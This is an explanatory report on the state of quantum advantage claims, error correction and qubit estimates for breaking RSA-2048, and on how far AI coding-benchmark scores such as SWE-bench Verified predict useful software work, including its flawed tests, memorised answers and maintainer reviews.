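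A gate is an operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes. A two-qubit gate can entangle the qubits, so that neither can be fully described on its own. A circuit is a sequence of gates. Amplitudes can be negative, so they reinforce each other for some results and cancel for others. By the end of the circuit, some strings of 0s and 1s are much more likely than others.

In random circuit sampling, researchers pick a circuit at random, run it, measure every qubit and record the resulting string of bits. They repeat the run, often a million times or more. The task is to produce each string with the probability that an error-free version of the circuit would give it. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, calls the task nearly useless. Theorists chose it because they wanted the smallest and most noise-tolerant computation that should still be very hard for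 a classical computer.

Hangleiter sets three conditions for a claim of quantum advantage, the term many researchers now prefer to supremacy. The device has to solve a task specified beforehand, which excludes just observing a physical system that is hard to simulate. The quantum computer's lead has to grow as the problem gets larger. And no classical computer of the day can solve the instance that the quantum computer solved. Hangleiter points out that without this last condition, an experiment with five qubits would count.

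### How Google's score came to 0.2%

Sycamore, Google's 2019 processor, produced a million strings from 53 qubits in 200 seconds. Google judged their quality with the linear cross-entropy score:

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the strings produced) − 1

Here n is the number of qubits, and a classical computer calculates the ideal probabilities. Random guessing picks strings with an average probability of 1/2ⁿ, which gives a score of 0. A perfect machine produces the likelier strings more often. In a large random circuit, its strings are on average twice as likely as random guesses, so it scores 1. A machine that runs perfectly a fraction F of the time and otherwise produces random strings scores F. The score is therefore a proxy for fidelity, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the machine's state matches the ideal one.

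Sycamore's hardest circuit had 430 two-qubit gates, 1,113 one-qubit gates and 53 readouts. With all qubits running at once, Google measured median error rates of 0.60% per two-qubit gate, 0.14% per one-qubit gate and 3.5% per readout. If errors strike independently, the survival probabilities multiply, as they did for the factoring circuits:

0.9940⁴³⁰ × 0.9986¹¹¹³ × 0.965⁵³ = 0.075 × 0.210 × 0.151 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

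The mean error rates are slightly higher and give a result of 0.15%. Google reported a score of 0.224%, between the two. The calculation is very sensitive to small differences. Raising the one-qubit error from 0.14% to 0.16% cuts the answer by a fifth. When Google multiplied the error rates of individual gates on easier circuits, the prediction came within 10 to 20% of the measured fidelity.

A score of 0.224% means that roughly one string in 450 carried any information. Google could detect it because the statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of strings, and the team collected 30 million of them from ten circuits. The score agreed with the product, which showed that errors in Sycamore multiplied as the standard theory of noise predicts. This answered some sceptics who had suspected that large quantum states might be too fragile to control.

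### From 10,000 years to minutes

Google estimated that a classical computer with a million processor cores would need 10,000 years to match Sycamore. Its method was to cut the processor into two halves, simulate each half separately, and add up the results over every way in which the 35 gates linking the halves could act. That meant 4³⁰ separate jobs. Google timed a thousand of them, at an average of 246 seconds, and scaled up. (The published figures multiply out to about 18,000 years, so the estimate was only ever a rough one.)

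Google also allowed for Sycamore's errors. A classical program only has to match Sycamore's fidelity of 0.2%, so it can compute just one in 500 of the combinations, which cuts the work by a factor of 500.

The estimate applied to one algorithm. IBM soon replied that a supercomputer could do the job in about two and a half days, using disk storage to hold the full list of amplitudes. Sycamore would still be about a thousand times faster, but the task would be within a supercomputer's reach. IBM's figure was also an estimate, and actual simulations came later. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) traces how they sped up. They used tensor networks, which turn a circuit into a web of small tables and multiply these together in an efficient order. The running time fell to days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs),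 then hours, then minutes, and finally classical machines produced better strings than Sycamore in less time.

China's Sunway supercomputer also ran a simulation in 304 seconds using 41.9 million cores, although according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026) its objective differed from that of the other studies. A sceptical review, *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), puts the total improvement in algorithms at ten orders of magnitude, which would cut 10,000 years to about half a minute.

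Hangleiter dates the first successful simulation to two years after the experiment. By that account, Google's claim initially met all three conditions but stopped meeting the last one in about 2021.

### The runs that nobody has simulated

Many people stopped following the subject at that point, but the experiments continued. The figures below come from Hangleiter. USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China. Quantinuum is a company that uses trapped ions as qubits, while the other machines use superconducting circuits.

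| Experiment | Qubits | Error per two-qubit gate | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | about 0.6% | Yes |
| USTC, 2021 | 56 | about 0.6% | No, but within reach |
| Google, 2024 | 70 | about 0.4% | No |
| USTC, 2025 | 83 | about 0.4% | No |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | 56 | about 0.15% | No |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 98 | below 0.15% | No |

Quantinuum's fidelity is around 10%, compared with roughly 0.1% for the superconducting machines. Its 56-qubit run is far harder to simulate than USTC's run of the same size, partly because any two ions can interact directly and partly because a classical program has to match the higher fidelity, so it can't skip nearly as much of the computation.

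In September 2026, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* reported another run, with 78 qubits and 40 cycles, on a machine that customers can use over the internet. The machine produced a million strings in 22 seconds. The same task is estimated to take more than a million years on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The 2019 experiment showed that such estimates are unreliable, because they assume today's algorithms. But the classical methods that caught up with Sycamore still take exponentially longer as circuits grow, and Hangleiter reports no breakthrough beyond them.

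Supremacy claims from photonic machines, which use light, have held up less well. These machines run a related task called boson sampling, and classical programs have reproduced the results behind every claim except one from 2025.

### A score that nobody can calculate

The cross-entropy score requires the ideal probability of each string, which no classical computer can calculate for these larger runs. Checking a noisy run is even harder than imitating it, because only an imitation can skip most of the work.

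Researchers therefore estimate the score indirectly. Google removed 22 of the 35 gates linking Sycamore's two halves, which made the probabilities feasible to compute, and measured the score on these simplified circuits. On circuits of up to 38 qubits, Google could also score the full version, and the two scores differed by 1% on average, with a spread of about 5%. The 0.224% is the score of the simplified 53-qubit circuits. Quantinuum used another test, which runs a circuit forwards and then backwards and counts how often the qubits return to their starting state. Hangleiter calls the result "a proxy of a proxy", since the score is already a proxy for fidelity.

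Relying on extrapolated scores is less of a problem than it sounds, because several kinds of extrapolation give the same answer and one has been tested directly. Once classical methods had caught up with Sycamore, researchers calculated the true score of the strings it produced in 2019 and found that it fell within the error bars of Google's estimate. No one has checked the larger runs this way.

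Treating the score as a measure of fidelity is riskier. If the noise is weak enough, the score and the fidelity fall together as circuits deepen. Above a certain noise threshold, the score can stay fairly high while the fidelity collapses. Some classical programs exploit this by cutting a circuit at carefully chosen places into pieces that are easy to simulate, and they still earn a score without coming anywhere near the right quantum state. Google's 2019 experiment was right at the threshold, and its later one was well below it.

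These programs don't yet match the experiments' scores. On circuits like Google's and USTC's, Hangleiter estimates that the programs' scores decay at a rate of 0.4 to 0.5 per layer of gates, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the hardware. Over 32 layers, a rate of 0.2 leaves a score of about 0.17%, while 0.4 leaves about 0.0003%. But the ranges meet at 0.4, and a better program could close the gap. The evidence is therefore stronger that the machines prepared states no classical computer can imitate than that no classical program can match their score.

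### The case for and against

When Hangleiter informally asked researchers in the field whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, fewer than half said yes. Many had dismissed the claim after the 2019 simulation and had not kept up with later experiments. Hangleiter thinks quantum advantage has been achieved, and compares the sampling experiments to the 1980s tests of Bell's inequality. Those tests gave strong evidence that nature violates a limit that any classical account of separated particles would obey, but they left loopholes that physicists closed over the following decades. In Hangleiter's view, the sampling experiments leave two loopholes: nobody has shown that the advantage survives as machines grow without error correction, and nobody can check the output without trusting the experimenter.

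Theorists have proved that if the error rate per gate stays fixed while the machine grows, a classical computer can simulate random circuit sampling efficiently. Hangleiter replies that engineers have reduced error rates faster than they have added qubits, so the fixed-noise limit doesn't describe the real machines. This fairly describes the last seven years, but the argument depends on that progress continuing.

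Hangleiter finds another objection harder to answer. The best theoretical evidence that sampling is hard applies to nearly perfect machines, with fidelity around 90%, while the superconducting ones reach about 0.1%. Nobody has proved that the task stays hard at such low fidelity. The evidence that it does is that people have tried for years to find a shortcut and failed. Quantinuum's runs are least affected by this problem.

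IBM and the French company Pasqal set a stricter standard in *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), which requires a guarantee that the output is correct and concludes that several sampling claims "remain unsubstantiated". The guarantee could come from a machine that corrects its errors, a problem whose answer is easy to check, such as factoring, or a problem where anyone can rank the answers, such as finding the lowest energy of a molecule. This requirement is reasonable for a customer, who needs to know that an answer is right, but it is too strict for the narrower question of whether a quantum speedup exists, since physicists routinely accept results that rest on a well-tested model of the noise.

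### Claims that others can check

In 2025 Google reported an experiment called Quantum Echoes, which measures how a disturbance spreads through a set of qubits. The output is a number instead of a list of random strings, so another good quantum computer could repeat the measurement and compare. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, report that the experiment took 2.1 hours, against an estimated 3.2 years on a classical supercomputer. In April 2026 *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* reported that a classical method Google had not tried also fails. The claim of quantum advantage has held up so far, but IBM's 127-qubit experiment of 2023, which also measured physical quantities, looked hard to simulate at first and classical programs soon reproduced it.

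IBM and the University of Chicago tried to make sampling checkable. They built their circuits mostly from Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate easily, and added check qubits that reveal errors. The machine discards every run that fails a check, and researchers can measure the fidelity of the rest directly. To make the circuits hard to simulate, they inserted T gates, which are not Clifford gates, only in places where they don't disturb the checks. In July, IBM (2026) announced a run with 70 error-detecting qubits and 468 T gates that took about 15 minutes, and its research director said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era".

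Manabe, Gu and Pan simulated the circuit within weeks (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). The experimenters then rearranged the qubits from a line into a ring, which put the new circuit beyond that method. In November, Qiu and colleagues sampled the ring circuit, which had 64 qubits and 314 T gates, on eight GPUs. They took 864 seconds and reached a fidelity of at least 0.908, while the quantum computer took 870 seconds and reached at least 0.349. In 21 minutes, they also sampled an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates, which the experimenters had estimated would take up to 10²⁵ seconds classically.

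The 70-qubit circuit was easy to simulate because its qubits were so strongly entangled. Half of the output bits behave exactly like coin flips, so a random number generator can supply them, and the state that determines the other half fits in the memory of two GPUs. Qiu and colleagues expect this method to become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits.

The ring circuit had a deeper problem, caused by the checks. Good checks leave few places where a T gate can be added without disturbing them, mostly near the end of the circuit, where a T gate makes classical simulation only a little harder. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues don't think every checkable circuit must have this weakness. But IBM's certificate of fidelity held up, while the claim that the circuit was hard to simulate classically did not, which is the reverse of the situation with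 ordinary random circuit sampling.

### How little carries over to useful work

Sampling tolerates errors that would ruin most other computations. If Sycamore had run a circuit with twice as many operations of every kind, its score would have fallen from 0.2% to 0.0004%. Measuring a score of F at one standard error above zero takes about 1/F² strings, so the number needed would have risen from 250,000 (50 seconds of running time) to 62.5 billion (nearly five months). Longer computations therefore need lower error rates or error correction, which the sampling records did not demonstrate. In its 2026 runs, IBM detected errors and discarded the affected results, leaving only 0.1% of the attempts in the 70-qubit run without T gates.

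The records also give little indication of how many useful problems suit a quantum computer. Matthias Troyer, who led Microsoft's quantum computing work, said in Gent's 2023 article *Quantum Computing's Hard, Cold Reality Check* that he saw exponential speedups in only two areas, factoring large numbers and simulating quantum systems. Many other proposals offer smaller speedups, and slow quantum hardware could have to run for centuries to overtake a single GPU. The closest sampling comes to an application is producing random numbers that a customer can verify as random, but with ordinary random circuits the verification takes about as much computation as simulating the machine.

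Hangleiter estimates that today's noisy processors can run a few thousand gates before errors overwhelm the signal. Breaking widely used encryption would take billions of gates on thousands of error-corrected qubits.

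## Which measurements track progress toward a quantum computer that breaks encryption?

The most useful measurement so far is how fast a protected qubit's error rate falls as engineers use more physical qubits to protect it. On Google's Willow chip in 2024, each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. Factoring records get more attention, but they barely change when this error reduction improves. Published estimates of the machine needed to break a standard form of encryption have also fallen, from 20 million physical qubits in 2019 to about 23,000 in October 2026, through better theory and more optimistic assumptions about hardware.

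The encryption in question is usually RSA-2048, which anyone could break by factoring a 2,048-bit number (about 617 digits) into its two primes. No known classical method can do that in a reasonable time. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, could, but only on a quantum computer that corrects its errors.

### How error correction works

The simplest error-correcting code stores a bit as three copies and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 10% chance of flipping, the vote fails only when at least two copies flip, which happens 2.8% of the time. With five copies, it fails 0.9% of the time. The code distance is the smallest number of errors that can change the stored value undetected, so it is 3 for three copies and 5 for five.

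Extra copies help only if each copy's error rate is below a threshold, which is 50% for this code. If each copy flipped 60% of the time, three copies would fail 65% of the time and five would fail 68% of the time.

Qubits are harder to protect from errors than ordinary bits because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys the information in it. They also suffer both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude. Google uses the surface code, which spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of data qubits. Measure qubits between them detect changes in groups of neighbouring data qubits without revealing what the group stores. The chip repeats these checks about every microsecond, and each round is called a cycle. A classical program called the decoder uses the pattern of results to infer which errors probably occurred.

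A surface code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits for one logical qubit. Its error rate per cycle is roughly

logical error = A / Λ^((d + 1)/2).

A is a constant, and Λ (lambda) is the suppression factor, the factor by which the logical error rate falls when the code distance rises by two. Λ is approximately the threshold divided by the physical error rate. The surface code's threshold is around 1%, partly because the error checks can also fail. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, Λ is about 2. If it is above the threshold, Λ is below 1 and a larger code increases the logical error rate.

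### From Willow to RSA-2048

Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, measured a logical error of 0.143% per cycle at distance 7 and a Λ of 2.14. Many applications need about one error in ten billion cycles. Getting there takes 22 more steps of two in distance:

0.143% / 2.14²² = 0.8 errors in ten billion cycles.

That means distance 51 and 5,201 physical qubits for each logical qubit. If Λ were 4, the same calculation would give 12 steps, distance 31 and 1,921 qubits. A chip with that Λ would also start from a lower error at distance 7, so it would need slightly fewer. Cutting physical errors by a little under half therefore reduces the number of qubits needed by almost two thirds.

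*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) describes a machine that has to protect up to 1,600 logical qubits for 12 hours at a million cycles a second, which gives 69 trillion chances for an error. At one error in ten billion, each run would have about 7,000 errors, so Gidney sets the target at one in 10¹⁵. With Willow's Λ of 2.14, a plain surface code would need distance 81 and about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit to reach that target. Gidney's design reaches it at distance 25 with 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit, which implies a Λ of about 11. Willow's shortfall in Λ therefore summarizes what it lacked better than its qubit count does.

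The extrapolation also assumes that errors keep falling at the same rate. Google tested this with a simpler code that corrects only one kind of error, which let it reach distance 29 on a 72-qubit chip. The error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion, because a burst of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits roughly once an hour. In 2024 the team did not know what caused the bursts. High-energy particles had caused an earlier floor of about one in a million, which a change to the chip's design removed.

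Willow's headline figure came from a decoder that ran after the experiment. On the 72-qubit chip, using a decoder that kept pace with the hardware raised the distance-5 error from 0.27% to 0.35%. That decoder took 63 microseconds to return a result, while Gidney's estimate allows 10. The Willow experiment also only stored a logical qubit and didn't test computing with one, which is harder.

### Why factoring records are a poor gauge

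As the circuits for 15 and 21 showed, the list of factored numbers can stay the same while gates improve greatly. *Extrapolating quantum factoring* (Cook, 2025) illustrates the problem with projecting that list forward. If 21 counts as factored, which Gidney disputes, the largest factored number grew by about half a bit in a decade. At that pace, quantum computers would reach the smallest RSA keys in about 20,000 years.

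Quantum factoring records above 21 usually depend on choosing an easy number or simplifying the problem beforehand. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched the published records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. They describe a common trick of picking factors that differ in only a few bits, so that a simple search finds them. Gidney jokingly announced that he had factored every number up to 255 with a quantum computer, though random guesses would have done as well because small cases are so easy to solve by accident. When asked about a prize for breaking small encryption keys, he objected that entrants would use circuits without error correction, which need different resources and scale differently, so the contest would be "measuring something irrelevant".

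Factoring records are also likely to jump. In Gidney's 2025 design, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion Toffoli gates, the three-qubit gates that use most of the computation's resources. A 2,048-bit number takes 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. It also requires a logical error rate about 11 times lower, but if each step in code distance cuts that rate by a factor of 4 (Λ = 4), two more steps are enough. A machine able to factor 1,024-bit numbers would therefore be close to factoring 2,048-bit ones, and today's records are little help in predicting either.

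Aaronson has compared asking when quantum computers will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion. No small explosion would come first, but physicists could track progress toward a chain reaction by counting neutrons, as Fermi's group did with its small piles. The suppression factor is the comparable measurement for quantum computers.

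Gidney (2025), in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, lists how long the group that became Google's quantum team could protect an ordinary bit against only one kind of error. The half-life was 100 microseconds in 2014, 3 milliseconds in 2021, 300 milliseconds in 2023 and 2 hours in 2024. It rises exponentially with the number of qubits, so if the number of qubits also rises exponentially, a long period of slow progress ends in a sudden jump.

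The last large improvement came mostly from a design change that stopped high-energy particles from disabling the chip, since the code grew only from 51 to 59 qubits. A similar obstacle could hold up logical qubits at any point. Gidney, who expects the quality barrier to be overcome within five years, illustrates the next improvement with the rule that quadrupling the physical qubits squares the error, taking it from one in a thousand to one in a million. That improvement is plausible, but the rule underestimates how many qubits it would take at Willow's scale. Google projects that an error of one in a million would require a distance-27 code with 1,457 qubits, about 15 times as many as distance 7 needs.

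### The shrinking machine for RSA-2048

Resource estimates give the number of physical qubits and the time that an algorithm needs on assumed hardware. The estimated number of qubits was about a billion in 2010, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Gidney and Ekerå (2019) lowered it to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its nearest neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% per gate, a cycle time of one microsecond and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds.

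Gidney's 2025 estimate kept all of those assumptions and put the requirement at under a million physical qubits running for less than a week. Earlier methods held numbers as long as the key in quantum memory. The newer one computes approximately, using small remainders, and needs about 1,400 logical qubits, down from over 6,000 in the 2019 version. It also stores each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits and uses less space to make the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

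The lower qubit count requires a longer runtime. The earlier estimate of 20 million qubits for eight hours is 6.7 million qubit-days, and Gidney's detailed figures, 897,864 qubits for 4.96 days, come to 4.5 million. The qubit count fell 22-fold, and total qubit-days fell by a third. Gidney saw no way to cut the qubit count tenfold again without changing the physical assumptions.

In 2026 three companies changed the estimates of the machine needed. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) replaces the surface code with codes that pack many logical qubits into one block but need links between qubits that aren't neighbours. Its machine would have fewer than 100,000 physical qubits and take about a month to break the encryption. That estimate assumes fast cycles. With millisecond cycles, typical of machines that use single atoms as qubits, finishing in a month would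 take 9.5 million qubits.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes designs for quantum computers whose atoms can be moved next to one another with lasers. Some of the designs for breaking RSA use only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms. The paper estimates that they need about 4d cycles per Toffoli gate, where d is the code distance, so at distance 20 Gidney's 6.5 billion gates would take roughly 16 years. A version with about 102,000 atoms could finish in 97 days. Both estimates assume one-millisecond cycles, while a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds per cycle.

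The lowest estimate for a run of days is 22,593 qubits, from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the French company Alice & Bob. Cat qubits store information in light trapped in a circuit. Adding photons makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only slightly more common, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct phase flips. The estimate assumes that each qubit has a bit flip about once in 100 years. If it happens once an hour, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. Experiments have not come close to two months between bit flips.

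| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 | 0.1% error, nearest neighbours |
| May 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 | the same |
| February 2026 | under 100,000 | 1 month | about 3 | 0.1% error, longer links |
| March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 | 0.1% error, movable atoms, slow cycles |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3 days | 0.07 | 0.05% phase flips, almost no bit flips |

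The estimated number of qubits needed fell almost 900-fold between the first and last rows, while Google's best-known chips grew from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from theory, and part of it came from shifting the difficulty from the qubit count to the last column. Each 2026 paper comes from a company developing the approach it describes, which doesn't make the calculations wrong but is a reason to read the assumptions before the total.

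Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic, may be broken before RSA-2048 because it uses shorter keys. By Pappalardo and colleagues' figures, breaking it takes about 120 times fewer Toffoli gates than breaking RSA-2048, and a machine with at most 30,000 cat qubits could do it in an hour.

### Defective qubits

All these estimates are harder to meet in practice because real chips have defective parts. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes "a perfect lattice". On IBM's 120-qubit ibm_miami chip, the median two-qubit gate error was 0.28% in June 2026, but the worst links failed up to 16.9% of the time. In *Error correction on an array of superconducting qubits with defective components*, Drouet, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026) found no place on the chip where a standard distance-5 code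 would avoid every defect.

In one comparison of ways to handle defective parts, ignoring the defects gave a logical error of 4.49% per round. Telling the decoder which parts were bad reduced this only to 4.22%. Rerouting the checks around the bad parts reduced it to 1.62%, which still did not beat the best distance-3 code. Rerouting can also weaken error protection. With the method in *LUCI in the Surface Code with Dropouts*, a single broken link or measure qubit leaves the code's distance against errors on the grid unchanged but halves its protection against errors that build up over time. An average gate error of 0.1% is therefore a weaker milestone than it sounds, since a few parts a hundred times worse can undo it.

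### QUOPS

Error rates and qubit counts describe parts of a quantum computer. QUOPS, a benchmark from Sandia National Laboratories and partners, measures the largest computation that the whole machine can complete (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*). Like DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, a US defence programme, it starts from the resources that useful problems require.

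The test runs random circuits of single-qubit rotations and two-qubit gates. A circuit's size is the number of rotations plus twice the number of two-qubit gates. The team checks the results by running circuits forwards and then backwards, as Quantinuum did for its sampling runs. A size counts as a success if circuits of that size keep at least 61% of their signal on average. The score is the largest successful size between the square and the cube of the number of qubits. This range excludes circuits narrow or shallow enough for a classical computer to simulate easily.

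Willow scored 216, IBM's ibm_boston 204 and Quantinuum's Helios-1 1,504. Several of the team work at Quantinuum, but Helios-1's lead can be explained by the superconducting chips' need to shuttle information between neighbouring qubits. The team estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take a score of 250 million, and that calculating the energy of FeMoco, a molecule that matters in fertiliser chemistry, would take 340 million. Helios-1 is therefore short of the RSA-2048 score by a factor of about 170,000. The conversion from Toffoli gates to QUOPS is approximate, but the error is unlikely to close a gap that wide.

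Speed is much less of a problem. Breaking RSA-2048 in five days requires about 5,700 operations a second. Willow reached 20 million, though Helios-1 reached only 303.

Projecting the scores forward would be a more credible version of Cook's calculation. Quantinuum's scores have doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's every 2.1, and at those rates they would reach the level needed for useful problems between 2050 and 2070. But without error correction, a machine's score can't exceed about one divided by twice its error rate, so the trend has to flatten unless machines switch to error correction. Error-corrected logical qubits in Helios-1 scored 40, compared with 1,504 for the bare hardware. Error correction currently lowers the score, and the score doesn't reflect any of its later benefit.

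That limits QUOPS as an early warning. Willow's suppression factor was a major advance, yet Willow scores almost the same as an IBM chip. QUOPS will become much more informative when an error-corrected machine first outscores every uncorrected one. According to the QUOPS paper, that will probably take 20 to 30 logical qubits built from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, and uncorrected machines will probably struggle to score much above 10,000.

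### Logical qubits in late 2026

In October and November 2026, Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues ran three logical qubits on a newer IBM chip that customers can use (*Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*, 2026). They entangled two of them with a fidelity above 93% and teleported states and gates between them. Avoiding bad qubits cut the distance-5 error from 1.9% to 0.9% per round. The lower rate was still about three times that of Google's distance-5 codes in 2024. It was also roughly the same as that of the best distance-3 codes on the IBM chip, so the chip's suppression factor was close to 1.

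Some of the results also rely on discarding runs. The main entanglement test kept about 40% of runs, and one that linked two logical qubits through a third kept 1.2%. A separate test examined whether repeated checks give a reliable reading, which logical gates depend on. Only 8 of 50 million runs failed after 170 rounds, which is impressive, but the test used a special circuit that the logical-qubit experiments did not. In *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing*, Palsberg, Cong and colleagues (2026) warn against treating isolated demonstrations like these as direct evidence that a design will scale.

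For neutral-atom computers, the size and accuracy records usually belong to different machines, as Menssen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*. JET's energy and gain records similarly came from different shots. Experimenters have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, with errors at half the threshold, and have held 6,100 in a single array without computing on them. The number of atoms has grown about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, reaching 100,000 atoms would take about five years from 6,100 or nine from 500.

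Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test that would be hard to fake. A quantum computer would break a 512-bit version of an old key-exchange scheme, which about 8% of the million most popular websites still accepted in 2015. Classical computers can already do this, but a quantum computer would need every component of the RSA-2048 attack and would have to run millions of Toffoli gates on 208 logical qubits. With cat qubits, the test would take about 6,700 physical qubits and 21 minutes.

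Anyone who waited for this test before replacing their encryption could have little time left, because breaking RSA-2048 would need only 3.4 times as many qubits. Gidney supports a draft US timetable that would deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he would prefer that security not depend on slow progress.

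## How well do AI benchmark scores predict useful work?

Benchmark scores are fairly good at showing which of two AI systems is more capable, but they have been poor at predicting how much work a system can do without help. In a study of one coding benchmark, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed its tests. Newer benchmarks use stricter reviews or real freelance projects. On one of the freelance benchmarks, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

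### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of faults that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and the code changes that fixed them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. Those 500 make up SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models.

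For each problem, the AI system gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. After the system edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, while the second passed on the old code and should still pass, to catch edits that break something else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a problem counts as solved only if every test passes. The score is the percentage of problems solved.

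Most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the reviewing engineers thought 39% would take an experienced colleague under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour. Nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized faults in Python projects. It would be much weaker evidence that AI can design new software or work in a company's private code.

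The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act step by step. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1 with their scaffold, while the model's developer reported 57.6% with a different one.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

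Some tests accept only one way of writing the fix. One looks for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for things the description never asks for. In one case, the original programmer fixed three faults at once and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% the year before, after checking 40 hard problems. If no system could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the record.

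Some systems solved such problems anyway, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 added six points to its score, as much as the record had gained in six months. Its written reasoning on one of them included a setting that the hidden tests required but that Django added only in a later version. Django's code is public, and AI developers train their models on public code. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce some of the problems or fixes word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

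This proves that the models had memorised some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much of each score came from memory. OpenAI recommended a harder related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer signs of memorisation. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder. That is about the level that scores on the older benchmark had reached when OpenAI stopped using it.

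### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

A fix can pass every test and still not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens. It asked four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) as they would any other. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes. The patches came from four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.

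The maintainers who reviewed the patches didn't know who had written them, and METR included 47 written by people. The projects had originally accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the automated ones, compared with 34.9 points before it.

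In METR's data, the five models tried 95 problems each and passed the automated tests on 265 of the 475 attempts, or 56%. Subtracting the 34.9-point gap leaves about 21% that a maintainer would have accepted, and dividing by 0.68 raises that to about 31%.

The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. The gap is real in any case, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

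Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the fault or broke other code, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but treated this as weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

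METR's most important caveat is that each agent submitted only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback on a patch and revises it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't satisfy a maintainer, and it expects better prompting would have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR told reviewers not to reject a patch for lacking tests, which favoured the AI patches. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and stronger models have since come out.

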